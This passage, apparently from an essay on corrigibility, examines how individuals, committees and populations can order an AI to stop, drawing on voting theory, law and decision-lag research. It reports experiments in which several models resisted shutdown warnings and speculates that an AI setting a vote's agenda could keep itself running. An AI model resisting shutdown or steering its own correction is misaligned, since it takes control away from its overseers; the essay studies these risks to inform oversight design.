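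Five per cent of the time, the AI is faulty and $\theta = 1$, and the human loses 50. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so on average she loses by using the AI, whatever she tells it.

Carey then considered an AI with a fixed rule to shut down on command, whatever it believes. The human can now recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the faulty AI can find a route around the point where the command would reach it. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module that is simple enough for people to verify, works despite large errors elsewhere, and gives the AI no incentive to remove it.

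An AI that reads a population's signals could easily make a sign error. If Mark's system counts every reply as interest, thousands of angry replies will raise its estimate of how much people like what it shows them, and stronger protest will make it more confident in that estimate.

An AI can be designed to obey an order without treating it mainly as evidence of what people want. Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, describes an AI that turns off because its overseer prefers that it do so at that moment. It needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want a machine to stop when they press its off button. He grants that if an AI obeys only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could make the two adversaries, and that CIRL has this weakness too. Benavoli and colleagues formally separate commands from information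 about preferences. In their game, the human sends a shutdown instruction alongside her preferences about the task, and her wishes about shutdown and about the task must be independent of each other.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that AIs will be so hard to stop. His dog prefers to eat what it finds in the street, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. An AI could likewise prefer to carry on until it is asked to stop, and then prefer to stop. A request to stop is also credible evidence that carrying on may end in catastrophe, especially if people can say how worried they are. Thorstad argues that an AI would ignore an emphatic request only if it were badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them, and that nobody has shown this to be likely. Carey's faulty AI is badly confused about human wishes, but we can't infer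 from that example how common such faults would be.

Experiments suggest that the wording of an order matters. Thorstad reviews the shutdown-warning experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which covered thirteen models. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when given no instruction about complying. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2 per cent. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. All these models date from 2025, and only the completion of some maths problems was at stake. Still, the models became easier to stop as the orders became more specific, and a diffuse public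 has the most trouble giving specific orders.

### Serving people who give no orders

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the clearest proposal for an AI that serves a whole population without waiting for orders. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

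CEV applies this to humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It acts where those wishes agree. Agreement depends on strength as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

If the extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI is supposed to call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down. Yudkowsky also proposed that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future, and should "listen carefully for 'no.'" He demoted this rule later in the same document, because requiring broad agreement could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

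Suppose an AI following CEV does something most people hate and loses a worldwide vote on whether it should continue. The AI treats the vote as one more piece of evidence. Yudkowsky writes that people's immediate decisions count for something, and that their votes would count for more as they grew wiser, but that the horror their future selves would predictably feel may outweigh what they want now. Correction comes from people's extrapolated selves. If those selves would not want CEV, the AI replaces itself or shuts down.

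Yudkowsky calls this an intrinsic escape hatch, but it works only if the extrapolation is sound. If it isn't, the AI has to use a faulty model to discover the model's fault, much as Carey's AI relies on a formula with the wrong sign. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky would let Fred's disagreement settle the matter once Fred has heard the argument, and he thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, because one that warned Fred and then granted a disastrous wish would not be helping him.

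This leaves room for a check by a living person. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and could only approve or reject it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, keeps this idea and explains why the judge should not be able to edit the outcome. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at its plans, the lack of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them, and if they could edit the plans, they could have put the deaths back. A judge who can only approve or reject cannot impose his own vision, but he can still block a good outcome.

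Arbital also advises against CEV for a first advanced AI and prefers an AI with limited tasks. Under either account, the judge rules before the AI is released. After that, people who object can only hope that the AI draws the right conclusion from their objections.

### Laws as orders given in advance

Populations give orders in the form of laws, many of them years in advance, so CEV may give less support than it seems to for the strong claim that corrigibility has no content without specific commands. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. Laws now address people, including those who act for companies and states. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the AI agents themselves, so the public's commands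 would be addressed directly to those agents.

Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the laws that apply, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

Some laws are specific enough to obey without guesswork. An example is "No bus route may go more than two hours without a bus during the day", if it binds the AI that sets the timetable. A legislature can spend years on such a law without delaying the correction, provided it finishes before the fault appears. "Operators shall provide an adequate service" is less specific. If the AI cuts a route from one bus an hour to one every ninety minutes, somebody has to decide whether the service is still adequate.

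The AI could decide for itself what a vague law requires, using past rulings as a guide, but it would again be guessing what its principal wants. A lawyer could advise it but would not speak for the public. A court can rule that a particular operator must restore a particular route, and that ruling is a specific command. So a population with courts can turn a vague law into a specific command even if its legislature never meets again, though it has to wait for the court to rule.

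A commenter on Christiano's essay proposes a similar division of labour for an AI that enforces a treaty. Neither party to the treaty could be allowed to correct the AI, but a judiciary could, even one too slow and expensive to enforce the treaty itself. The commenter adds that somebody would still have to work out how to set up the judiciary.

Laws are less useful against faults that nobody foresaw. Mark's system may not break any law. An AI that followed every law to the letter would keep polarising his users until a legislature passed a new law or a court reinterpreted an old one.

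### Why a stop order needs less agreement

The town with the petition could also just tell its AI to stop. Suppose a residents' assembly of 100 members has the power to give the AI orders. Twenty-five members are happy with the new timetable. The other 75 agree with the petition that it leaves people stranded, but they favour different steering orders:

- "Run the old routes again from Monday" (30 members).
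- "Keep the new routes, but run at least one bus an hour on each" (25 members).
- "Keep the new timetable, and send a minibus to any stop within half an hour of a call" (20 members).

All three orders would address the complaint, but none has a majority. An AI's best guess would be to bring back the old routes, which would disappoint 45 of the 75 members who complained. Any of the three orders might beat the present timetable in a straight vote, but the assembly would first have to choose which one to put forward, and in majority votes among three options, each option can lose to one of the others.

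The stop order is "Stop setting the timetable." Suppose the buses would then run on a reduced emergency timetable that the town drew up before it installed the AI. The emergency timetable is nobody's first choice, but if all 75 unhappy members prefer it to the AI's timetable, the stop order passes by 75 votes to 25. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the assembly has only a partial ordering, because it ranks the AI's timetable below the emergency one but leaves the three remedies unranked. That partial ordering is enough for the assembly to stop the AI.

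A stop order also takes less information to express than a more specific command, so the AI has less to interpret and the members have less to disagree about. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a choice among three remedies takes about 1.6 bits and a full timetable takes thousands.

They can still disagree about whether to stop. If the 20 who want minibuses think the emergency timetable is worse than the present one, the vote is 55 to 45. If the 25 who want hourly buses think so too, the order fails 30 to 70, although three quarters of the assembly still want a change.

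The result therefore depends heavily on what happens after the stop, which somebody has to arrange beforehand. Without an emergency timetable, a vote to stop the AI would be a vote for no buses at all. If the AI dispatches ambulances, even a unanimous assembly might not dare to order a stop. Stopping the AI also postpones the choice among the three remedies and the question of who may switch it back on.

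The assembly can order the AI to stop because the town has given it that power. The 8,000 people who signed the petition don't have that power, even if all of them want the AI to stop. If the town had a rule that 5,000 signatures suspend the AI, their petition would have become a stop order at the 5,000th signature. Without such a rule, the AI can treat the petition only as evidence of what people want.

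## Turning many people's orders into one

The residents' assembly decides by majority vote. If a group has no agreed rule like this, its AI has to combine the members' orders itself, and a method that suits one person may not suit a group.

Suppose an AI's principal is a group of five people. Each in turn tells it to do A or B, and their answers are A, A, A, A, B. An AI that obeys the latest order does B, though four of the five want A. If the person who wants B had spoken first, it would have done A.

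If one person had said A four times and then B, the AI would be right to do B, perhaps after checking that she meant it, because she would have changed her mind. Nobody in the group has changed their mind. One remedy is for the AI to sort orders into time steps. Votes cast as part of one collective decision belong to the same time step, like ballots in an election, even if they are cast hours apart. The AI combines the votes within a time step by an aggregation rule such as majority voting, and lets a later time step override an earlier one. Monday's meeting then produces A by four votes to one. If Friday's meeting prefers B by three to two, the AI switches to B.

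To turn many orders into one, the AI has to know who belongs to the group, when voting closes and which rule applies. If two of Friday's three votes for B came from visitors, B has lost. If the group requires a two-thirds majority for a change, three votes out of five are not enough. Suppose the votes arrive in the order A, A, B, B, B. A leads two to one after three votes, but B wins three to two after five. An AI that could choose when to close the vote could therefore choose the result.

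Language models have had little preparation for this. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers normally train them on conversations with a single user. The interfaces the researchers tested had no separate roles for each user, so everyone's messages had to go into a single user turn, with the names included as text. In that format, five people's votes look much like one person repeatedly changing their mind.

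Yang and colleagues gave 26 models simulated workplaces in which, for example, a chief executive orders a halt to work on a new product and an engineer asks to continue. The model was supposed to follow the more senior person where their requests conflicted. The best models scored about 97 out of 100 at choosing which requests to follow. Conflict still made them worse at carrying out the requests, with accuracy falling from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 92.4 to 82.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. In a separate task, the models scheduled meetings, which, like holding a vote, requires keeping track of who has answered. The best model found a valid time in 80.1 per cent of cases.

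These tests ranked people instead of taking a vote. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for AI agents with several users, likewise gives each user a fixed level of authority. A ranking keeps the AI from deferring to whoever spoke last, but if the top-ranked person has a view on everything, the AI in effect has an individual principal with some advisers. Yang and colleagues do not recommend their ranking for real use. They want authority to come from an explicit, auditable policy and users to be able to contest the AI's decisions.

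### Majorities that go round in circles

Majority voting can fail to settle on one option, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose a group's three equal blocs disagree about whether to stop a faulty AI, roll it back to an earlier version or let it continue. One majority may prefer stopping it to rolling it back, another may prefer rolling it back to letting it continue, and a third may prefer letting it continue to stopping it.

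| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Stop | Roll back | Continue |
| Bloc 2 | Roll back | Continue | Stop |
| Bloc 3 | Continue | Stop | Roll back |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer stopping to rolling back, Blocs 1 and 2 prefer rolling back to continuing, and Blocs 2 and 3 prefer continuing to stopping, so each option loses to another by two to one.

Suppose the AI is running and always obeys the latest majority. The group votes to roll it back, then to stop it, then to let it continue. The group is now back where it began and can repeat the cycle. Time steps don't prevent this, because each vote is a separate, valid decision.

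The group could hold only two votes, the first between two of the options and the second between the winner and the third option. The option that enters last then always wins. For example, if "continue" enters last, stopping beats rolling back in the first vote, then loses to continuing in the second. Whoever orders the votes therefore decides the outcome, and a busy committee might well ask its AI to draw up the agenda. An AI that wanted to keep running would only have to put "continue" last. A corrigible AI would not exploit this, but it would still have to put the options in some order, and so would still determine the winner.

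Voters can defend themselves by looking ahead. If "continue" comes last, they can see that it would beat stopping but lose to rolling back. Bloc 1 would rather stop the AI, but it does better to vote for rolling back in the first round, and rolling back wins. However, whoever sets the agenda can anticipate this and put "stop" last, in which case "continue" wins.

*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* finds that an agenda setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, when all the types of agenda allowed by common parliamentary practice are considered. Earlier theorists had considered only one type and held that the setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters but much less over strategic ones. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that control of the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances,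 though the limits of those circumstances were still unknown. The research arose partly from a vote in the researchers' own large flying club on which aircraft to have.

The US House of Representatives has tried something close to obeying the latest majority. Under its "king-of-the-hill" rules, members voted on several alternatives in turn, and the last one to win a majority prevailed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Queen-of-the-Hill Rules in the House of Representatives* (2015), the House set up 87 such series of votes between 1981 and 1994, and people came to believe that the order significantly affected the outcome. Yet in 81 of the 87, no more than one alternative won a majority, so no later winner displaced an earlier one. Since 1995 the House has occasionally let the alternative with the most votes prevail instead, which in effect treats the whole series as one time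 step.

Cycles also seem to be rare when whole populations vote. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys in which voters from 59 countries had rated parties or candidates, and worked out who would have won each head-to-head contest. They found no cycle that left an election without an overall winner in 212 parliamentary elections, and one in 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

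Their explanation is that voters' preferences have a structure. If people can place the options on a line, such as left to right, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite, majorities cannot form a cycle. Blocs 1 and 2 fit this pattern, on a line from stopping through rolling back to continuing. Bloc 3 does not, because it wants to continue but likes rolling back, the middle option, least. Perhaps it thinks the old version was worse than none. If it preferred rolling back to stopping, rolling back would beat both other options, so there would be no cycle.

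Elections give less reassurance about steering orders. The surveys covered at most nine parties or candidates, while people could tell an AI to do thousands of different things, often on technical questions where no familiar line orders the options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers at least three people who rank $n$ options at random, and proves that the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options is at least

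$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. As the number of options grows, a cycle becomes almost certain. Real preferences are not random, though, and a cycle does no harm if it involves only unpopular options. Barbaro and Kurella found four cases in which some alternatives formed a cycle but another beat them all.

A straight vote between stopping the AI and letting it continue cannot produce a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three options. Stop orders therefore have another advantage besides needing less agreement.

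### When voters have a reason to mislead

Members of a group may also get a result they prefer by misrepresenting what they want. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this can happen under every voting system that leaves nothing to chance, unless one person decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible.

Suppose a committee of five votes on the same three options. The option with the most votes wins, and a tie for first place leaves the AI running. Two members want to continue, two want to roll back, and the fifth wants to stop the AI but would accept rolling it back. If she votes honestly, the other two options tie and the AI continues, which is the result she likes least. If she votes to roll back, rolling back wins three to two.

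The AI can still obey that result as a command, but if it treated the votes as evidence, it would wrongly conclude that nobody wanted it stopped.

Two papers from 2020 apply Gibbard's theorem to CIRL, in which an AI learns what people want by watching them. With one person, the human and the AI have the same goal, so she has good reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers an AI that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares about her own payoff, so she may exaggerate what she wants to make the AI favour her.

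They conclude that the theorem applies if people care little about the demonstration itself and a lot about what the AI does afterwards. Ideally, each person would have one best way to behave, whatever the others did. But the only methods that ensure this either restrict the AI to two courses of action or let one person choose. Methods that use chance can only be random mixtures of similarly limited methods, such as drawing a member by lot and obeying her.

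In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a program can quickly work out the most effective misleading demonstration for a widely used family of learning methods. They compare the problem to what happened to Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which learned from its conversations. Pranksters took less than a day to teach it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

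Their way out is to learn from actions that matter to the people who perform them. Person $i$ now cares about

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}[R_i(\tau_R)],$$

where $R_i$ is her payoff, $\tau_i$ is what she does, $\tau_R$ is what the AI then does, and $\beta$ is the weight she puts on the results of her own action. The researchers call a situation "collegial" if this weight is large enough. Take the simplest case, in which she and the AI each choose one action and payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. A misleading action costs her at least one point, which counts for $\beta$, and swaying the AI can gain her at most $M$. If $\beta > M$, honesty always pays.

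That condition is demanding because, if payoffs run from 0 to 10, people have to care more than ten times as much about the results of their own actions as about the results of the AI's. A smaller weight still helps. With three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, one third of possible preferences give a voter a reason to act strategically when $\beta = 0$, but only one ninth do when $\beta = 1$.

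Warehouse workers who pack goods by hand for months before a robot copies them might come close to meeting the condition, since packing badly to mislead the robot would make their own jobs harder. But someone voting on whether to correct the robot loses nothing by filling in the ballot dishonestly, so $\beta$ is about zero, and in a large population the AI's later behaviour is nearly all that anyone cares about. The condition therefore helps more with teaching an AI than with correcting it. Fickinger and colleagues mention two other ways to prevent manipulation, which are relying on preferences that fit along a line and making people pay for their influence. They set aside the first because real preferences are often more complicated, and the second because their model has no payments. They describe the general problem as open.

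Honest orders may not be enough either. Suppose two people rate three settings for a machine. One gives them 6, 4 and 0 points, and the other gives them 0, 4 and 6. The middle setting has the highest total, 8 points against 6 for each of the others, but neither person would order it. An AI that sees only their orders cannot know that it is the best compromise.

### A group that contradicts itself

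A group often has to give reasons for its decisions as well, and majority voting can make its reasons contradict its orders. Suppose three overseers have agreed to stop their AI if it is doing serious harm and they can stop it safely, and otherwise to leave it running. They vote as follows:

| | Is it doing serious harm? | Can we stop it safely? | Should we stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
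| Overseer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Overseer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each overseer is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for stopping the AI and a majority also votes against stopping it. The AI carries on if it follows the vote on the last question, but stops if it applies the agreed rule to the votes on the first two.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract was valid, and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, while only a minority holds the defendant liable. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. All three vote against it, although a majority agrees on each point in its favor, namely that the danger is serious, that the equipment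 would work and that they can afford the loss.

The problem goes beyond majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no procedure for combining judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- It gives no member special weight.
- It treats every question in the same way.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments that includes everything they imply.

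The votes can take place on different days. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose it votes against the cuts and also refuses to borrow. If an AI managed the budget, the rule that later orders prevail would not settle what it should do. September's order conflicts with the two earlier ones taken together, so the AI would still have to choose between giving up the tax cut and the defence spending. Unless the party has said which matters more, the AI should ask.

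Groups can avoid the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. The overseers could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers settle the third, in which case the AI stops. They could let a chair decide whenever their votes conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. They could also require a larger majority. If a group votes on $k$ questions and accepts only what more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support, its judgments will never contradict each other. For three questions the threshold is more than two thirds, so all three overseers would have to agree. They don't all agree on any question in the table, so they would issue no order, and the AI would follow its default for silence.

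List and Pettit argue that a group must keep its judgments consistent to pursue its own purposes. It can therefore have a settled position that most of its members would reject. If the three overseers have agreed to vote only on the reasons, "stop" is the group's order, even though two of them think stopping is a mistake. An AI that asked each of them privately and carried on because most opposed stopping would be overruling its principal.

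### How far a fixed rule solves the problem

These results show that any rule for producing a group's order will sometimes have an unattractive outcome, not that a group cannot give an order. Groups choose a rule anyway, in constitutions and standing orders, before anyone knows whom it will favour. Under an ordinary rule of the US House, for example, members may not amend text they have already amended. Once they have adopted a full substitute for a bill, they can offer no more amendments to it, so a cycle cannot go on for ever. The House's decision may depend on which substitute came up first, but it is still a decision that an AI could obey.

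Corrigibility requires a specific command from the AI's principal, and such a command is nearly enough. It need not be the best possible summary of what the group's members want. If Mickey orders the broom to stop because of a coin toss, it should still stop.

A committee can meet this standard fairly easily. It has a list of members, a quorum and a chair, and its secretary can send the AI a signed statement of the result. The AI then only has to recognise the signature, without counting votes or deciding when voting closed. Someone other than the AI should set the agenda and settle disputes about the rules, since either job would give the AI influence over its own correction. With those precautions, a committee can act as one principal, and the AAAAB problem disappears. Members can still vote strategically or keep repeating the same arguments, but that affects which order they give, not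 whether the AI has one to obey.

The same answer works for a population where a parliament, a court or a minister has clear authority over the AI, because the AI deals with a small body or an official who can sign an order. It also works for a referendum with a fixed question and an official count, and for software that already takes orders from the votes of its digital token holders. But a referendum can take months, and whoever writes the question decides what voters can choose. If the only options are keeping the present AI and shutting it down completely, voters cannot order a repair, even if most of them want one.

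Many populations have no rule for who can give a particular AI orders on their behalf. A chatbot's users may live in a hundred countries with no common electorate, and a national constitution may not settle whether a regulator, a court or the legislature can give orders to a private company's system. Two bodies may each claim that authority and issue opposite orders. The AI cannot settle their dispute with an aggregation rule, because it does not know whose votes to count. If it picks one of them on its own judgment, it is choosing its principal. It could stop while they argue, but only if somebody with undisputed authority has made stopping the default.

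## How long individuals, committees and assemblies take to decide

A group with an agreed voting rule and clear authority over an AI may still use them too late. However, in a laboratory experiment, the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan found that groups made decisions no more slowly than individuals. The result surprised them both. Like most people, Blinder had expected groups to be slower, and he still thought so after a term as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, where a committee sets interest rates. He described committees as "inertial", meaning that they tend to leave things as they are.

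### Groups in the laboratory

Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, gave students a simulated urn that began with equal numbers of blue and red balls. Just before one of the first ten draws, chosen at random, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour. The students knew the mix would change, but not when or which colour would increase. They drew balls one at a time until they felt ready to name the colour.

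Each round began with 40 points. A right answer added 60, and every draw between the change and the answer subtracted one. A student who answered seven draws after the change therefore scored 93 if right and 33 if wrong. Students who answered before the change also lost a point per draw.

One hundred students took part in 20 groups of five. Each student played 30 rounds alone and 60 with the group. A majority could decide in half of the group rounds, and all five had to agree in the other half.

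In a second experiment, another twenty groups of five students ran a simulated economy for 20 quarters at a time. They set the interest rate to keep unemployment near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent. At some point in the first ten quarters, demand permanently rose or fell, and the students had to spot this among smaller random movements. Here the lag was the number of quarters between the shift and the group's first change to the interest rate.

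| | Urn: average lag (draws) | Urn: right colour | Economy: average lag (quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 6.40 | 84.3% | 2.45 |
| Groups | 6.60 | 89.3% | 2.30 |
| Groups under majority rule | 6.85 | 89.2% | 2.2 |
| Groups that had to be unanimous | 6.34 | 89.5% | 2.4 |

Neither difference in lag between groups and individuals is statistically significant. The urn experiment is also large enough to make a big difference unlikely. Its gap of 0.2 draws has a margin of error of roughly 0.36 either way, so groups were probably at most 9 per cent slower. Groups also reached this speed without making more mistakes. In the simulated economy, their first interest-rate move was in the right direction 90.5 per cent of the time, against 84.3 per cent for individuals.

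Requiring unanimity did not slow the groups down, and in the urn experiment the unanimous groups were slightly faster. Blinder and Morgan noticed that once three or four students agreed, the rest nearly always agreed too, at once, whichever rule applied, and in one group everyone agreed to decide by majority vote.

The groups in these experiments all had five members and no leader. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students in groups of four or eight. About half of the groups had a leader, the best individual player, who announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. Individuals and groups both took about 3.3 quarters to react. After allowing for ability, groups of eight were 0.02 quarters faster than groups of four, and groups with a leader were 0.29 quarters faster than groups without one. Neither difference is statistically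 significant, but the estimates are rough. The data are compatible with groups of eight being as much as 0.8 quarters slower than groups of four, about a quarter of the whole lag.

### From draws to minutes

These experiments measure lag in information rather than time. Blinder and Morgan did not time the students or put them under time pressure, though they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. They thought this irrelevant to central banks, since "no one cares about how many hours the committee meetings last," but the hours would matter if an AI were doing damage during the meeting.

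How much the talking matters depends on how quickly information arrives. Suppose a decision takes $n$ observations, which arrive at intervals of $g$, followed by a discussion of length $m$. The total time is

$$n g + m.$$

This example uses $n$ from the urn experiment and two invented deliberation times: ten seconds for one person and ten minutes for a group of five. If observations come once a month, as many economic statistics do, the person needs 6.4 months and the group 6.6. If they come once a second, the person needs about 16 seconds and the group a little over ten minutes, which is 37 times as long.

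The experiments also cover only part of a correction. The lag starts at the change, so it includes the time the students took to notice the change and decide what it was. To word and deliver the order, they only had to tell the experimenter or click a button.

All the students were already in the room, looking at the same screen. They shared a score, so nobody gained by holding out, and no other group had to approve their choice. Blinder and Morgan acknowledge that their students never disagreed about the goal and never faced a crisis. They add that they would not send an army platoon out without a commanding officer.

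### Getting the members together

When a committee decides only at its regular meetings, most of the delay before a decision may be the wait for the next meeting. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, about 46 days apart. If it never met in between, a problem arising at a random time would wait about 23 days on average before the committee could vote on it.

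The Federal Open Market Committee avoids this by meeting remotely when it has to. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call* (2008), Ben Bernanke, then the chairman, opened a call on 9 January 2008 by apologising for the awkward time. He had returned from Basel only the day before and had not been able to speak to many members in advance. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020) record a video meeting at 10 a.m. on a Sunday, in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic.

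A committee can be easier to reach than a single person. Suppose that each of five people has a 90 per cent chance of answering an urgent call within the hour, independently of the others. If one named person has to give the order, the chance of reaching that person in time is 90 per cent. If any three of the five can give it together, the chance of reaching enough of them is 99 per cent. If all five have to take part, the chance falls to 59 per cent.

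A unanimity rule may therefore add no delay in the laboratory, where everyone is already present, but cause long delays elsewhere. The figures are based on the assumption that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons. A public holiday or a network failure could make all five unreachable at once, especially if the faulty AI runs the network.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

People who agree that something must change may still put it off, because each hopes that somebody else will bear the cost. Alesina and Drazen (1989) modelled this in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* to explain why governments let large deficits and high inflation continue long after everyone can see they have to end.

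In their model, two groups in a country have to agree on a tax rise. Until they do, the government covers part of its deficit by means that hurt both groups, such as printing money. Whichever group gives in first pays the larger share of the new taxes. Each group knows how much the delay hurts its own members but can only guess how much it hurts the other's, so each waits, hoping the other is worse off. The longer neither gives in, the more each learns about how much the other can stand. Eventually, one decides that waiting is no longer worth it.

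Alesina and Drazen say that any policy change with strong effects on who pays can lead to such a standoff. Two departments of a company might both want a faulty AI repaired, with most of the bill going to whichever department gives in. In simplified form, a department will hold out for another week if

$$p\,(2\alpha - 1)\,C > c.$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the repair, $\alpha$ is the share paid by the department that gives in, $p$ is the chance that the other department gives in this week, and $c$ is what another week of the fault costs the department that is deciding.

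Suppose the repair costs 100 and each week's delay costs each department 3. If the loser pays 80 and the winner 20, winning is worth 60, so a department will wait another week if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance that the other will give in that week. If the split is 60 to 40, winning is worth only 20, and the chance must be above 15 per cent. With an even split, neither department gains by waiting. Alesina and Drazen prove that the same pattern holds in their full model, where an even split brings immediate agreement and a more unequal split makes the expected delay longer.

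In this model, a single decision-maker would act at once because no one else could bear the burden. Different interests alone would not cause a delay, because if both sides knew which of them the delay hurt more, that side would give in immediately.

The model also implies that protecting people from a problem can prolong it. Alesina and Drazen expect countries that soften the effects of inflation, for instance by tying wages to prices, to take longer to end it. A department that keeps a manual backup for its AI is safer, but it can also wait longer for the other department to take on the burden.

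In several historical cases, the right order was available to politicians years before they gave it. The programme with which Raymond Poincaré stabilised the French currency in 1926 closely resembled the one he had tried in 1924. The Israeli government had earlier rejected many parts of the plan it adopted in July 1985.

Evidence from a large sample of countries fits the model. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, found that governments were more likely to stabilise their economies during a crisis, just after taking office, when they had a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. A crisis makes waiting more harmful, and an election can show both sides which of them is stronger. But a government that ignored its problems until they became desperate would also act in a crisis, so this pattern alone does not show that a standoff caused the delay.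 Under either explanation, people who wait for a crisis before correcting an AI may have little time left before the harm is irreversible.

### Bodies that can block each other

Some bodies can't change anything without the consent of others. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree to a change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he notes that changing US law requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of both chambers override the president. In Greece, only the parliament must agree.

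Adding veto players can make change harder, but how much harder depends on what they want. Suppose a hospital's AI may work unsupervised for 10 hours a day, and the regulator and the health ministry must both agree to any change. The regulator wants 2 hours and the ministry wants 6, and each prefers figures closer to its ideal. The regulator would accept any cut. The ministry would accept only figures between 2 and 10, because 2 is as far from its ideal as 10 is. They can therefore agree on any figure in that range.

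Giving a veto to a medical council that wants 4 hours makes no difference, because the council would accept every figure that the other two accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". But if the veto goes to an association of hospital owners that wants 12 hours, no change from 10 hours is possible, because the owners prefer 10 to anything lower, and the regulator and the ministry prefer 10 to anything higher.

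Requiring unanimity did no harm in Blinder and Morgan's laboratory because the students, who each had a veto, all wanted the same thing. Governments often want different things. For years, the member states of what is now the European Union took most decisions unanimously. After the Single European Act introduced voting by qualified majority in 1987, they passed hundreds of measures and completed their single market within five years. The new voting rule was probably not the only reason, since governments that adopted it to build a single market must already have wanted one.

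Tsebelis also compares two parliaments, each with five parties of equal size. In the first, any three parties can pass a law, so no party has a veto. In the second, three parties have formed a lasting coalition, and each of them can veto any law. The second parliament has fewer ways to change an existing policy, although it looks more orderly. A committee that always relies on the same bare majority has the same weakness.

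Veto player theory predicts which changes are possible, but not how long they take. If no alternative suits every veto player, there is no limit on how long the decision can take. If at least one does, the players may agree within an hour or, if there are several, argue for months over which to choose.

### How long real bodies have taken

In January 2008, during the financial crisis, a Federal Reserve committee decided to cut interest rates between its regular meetings. According to the minutes, most participants on a call on 9 January thought that substantial further cuts might well be necessary, and they discussed when to make them. The committee voted 12 days later, on a second call on 21 January, and gave the Federal Reserve Bank of New York a specific command to lower the main interest rate to around 3.5 per cent.

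The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) announced the cut the next morning. One member, William Poole, voted against it because he wanted to wait for the scheduled meeting a week later, and another member was absent. Under a unanimity rule, either of them could have delayed the cut.

In 2020 the committee was faster. FocusEconomics' *United States* (2020) dates the first public signal to 28 February, when the chair, Jerome Powell, said the Federal Reserve was assessing the risks of the coronavirus and stood ready to act. The members met by video on the evening of 2 March, according to Daily Sabah's *Coronavirus impact may not be as long lasting as 2008 crisis* (2020), and announced a half-point cut in interest rates the next day.

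The table sets these two decisions beside six other cases:

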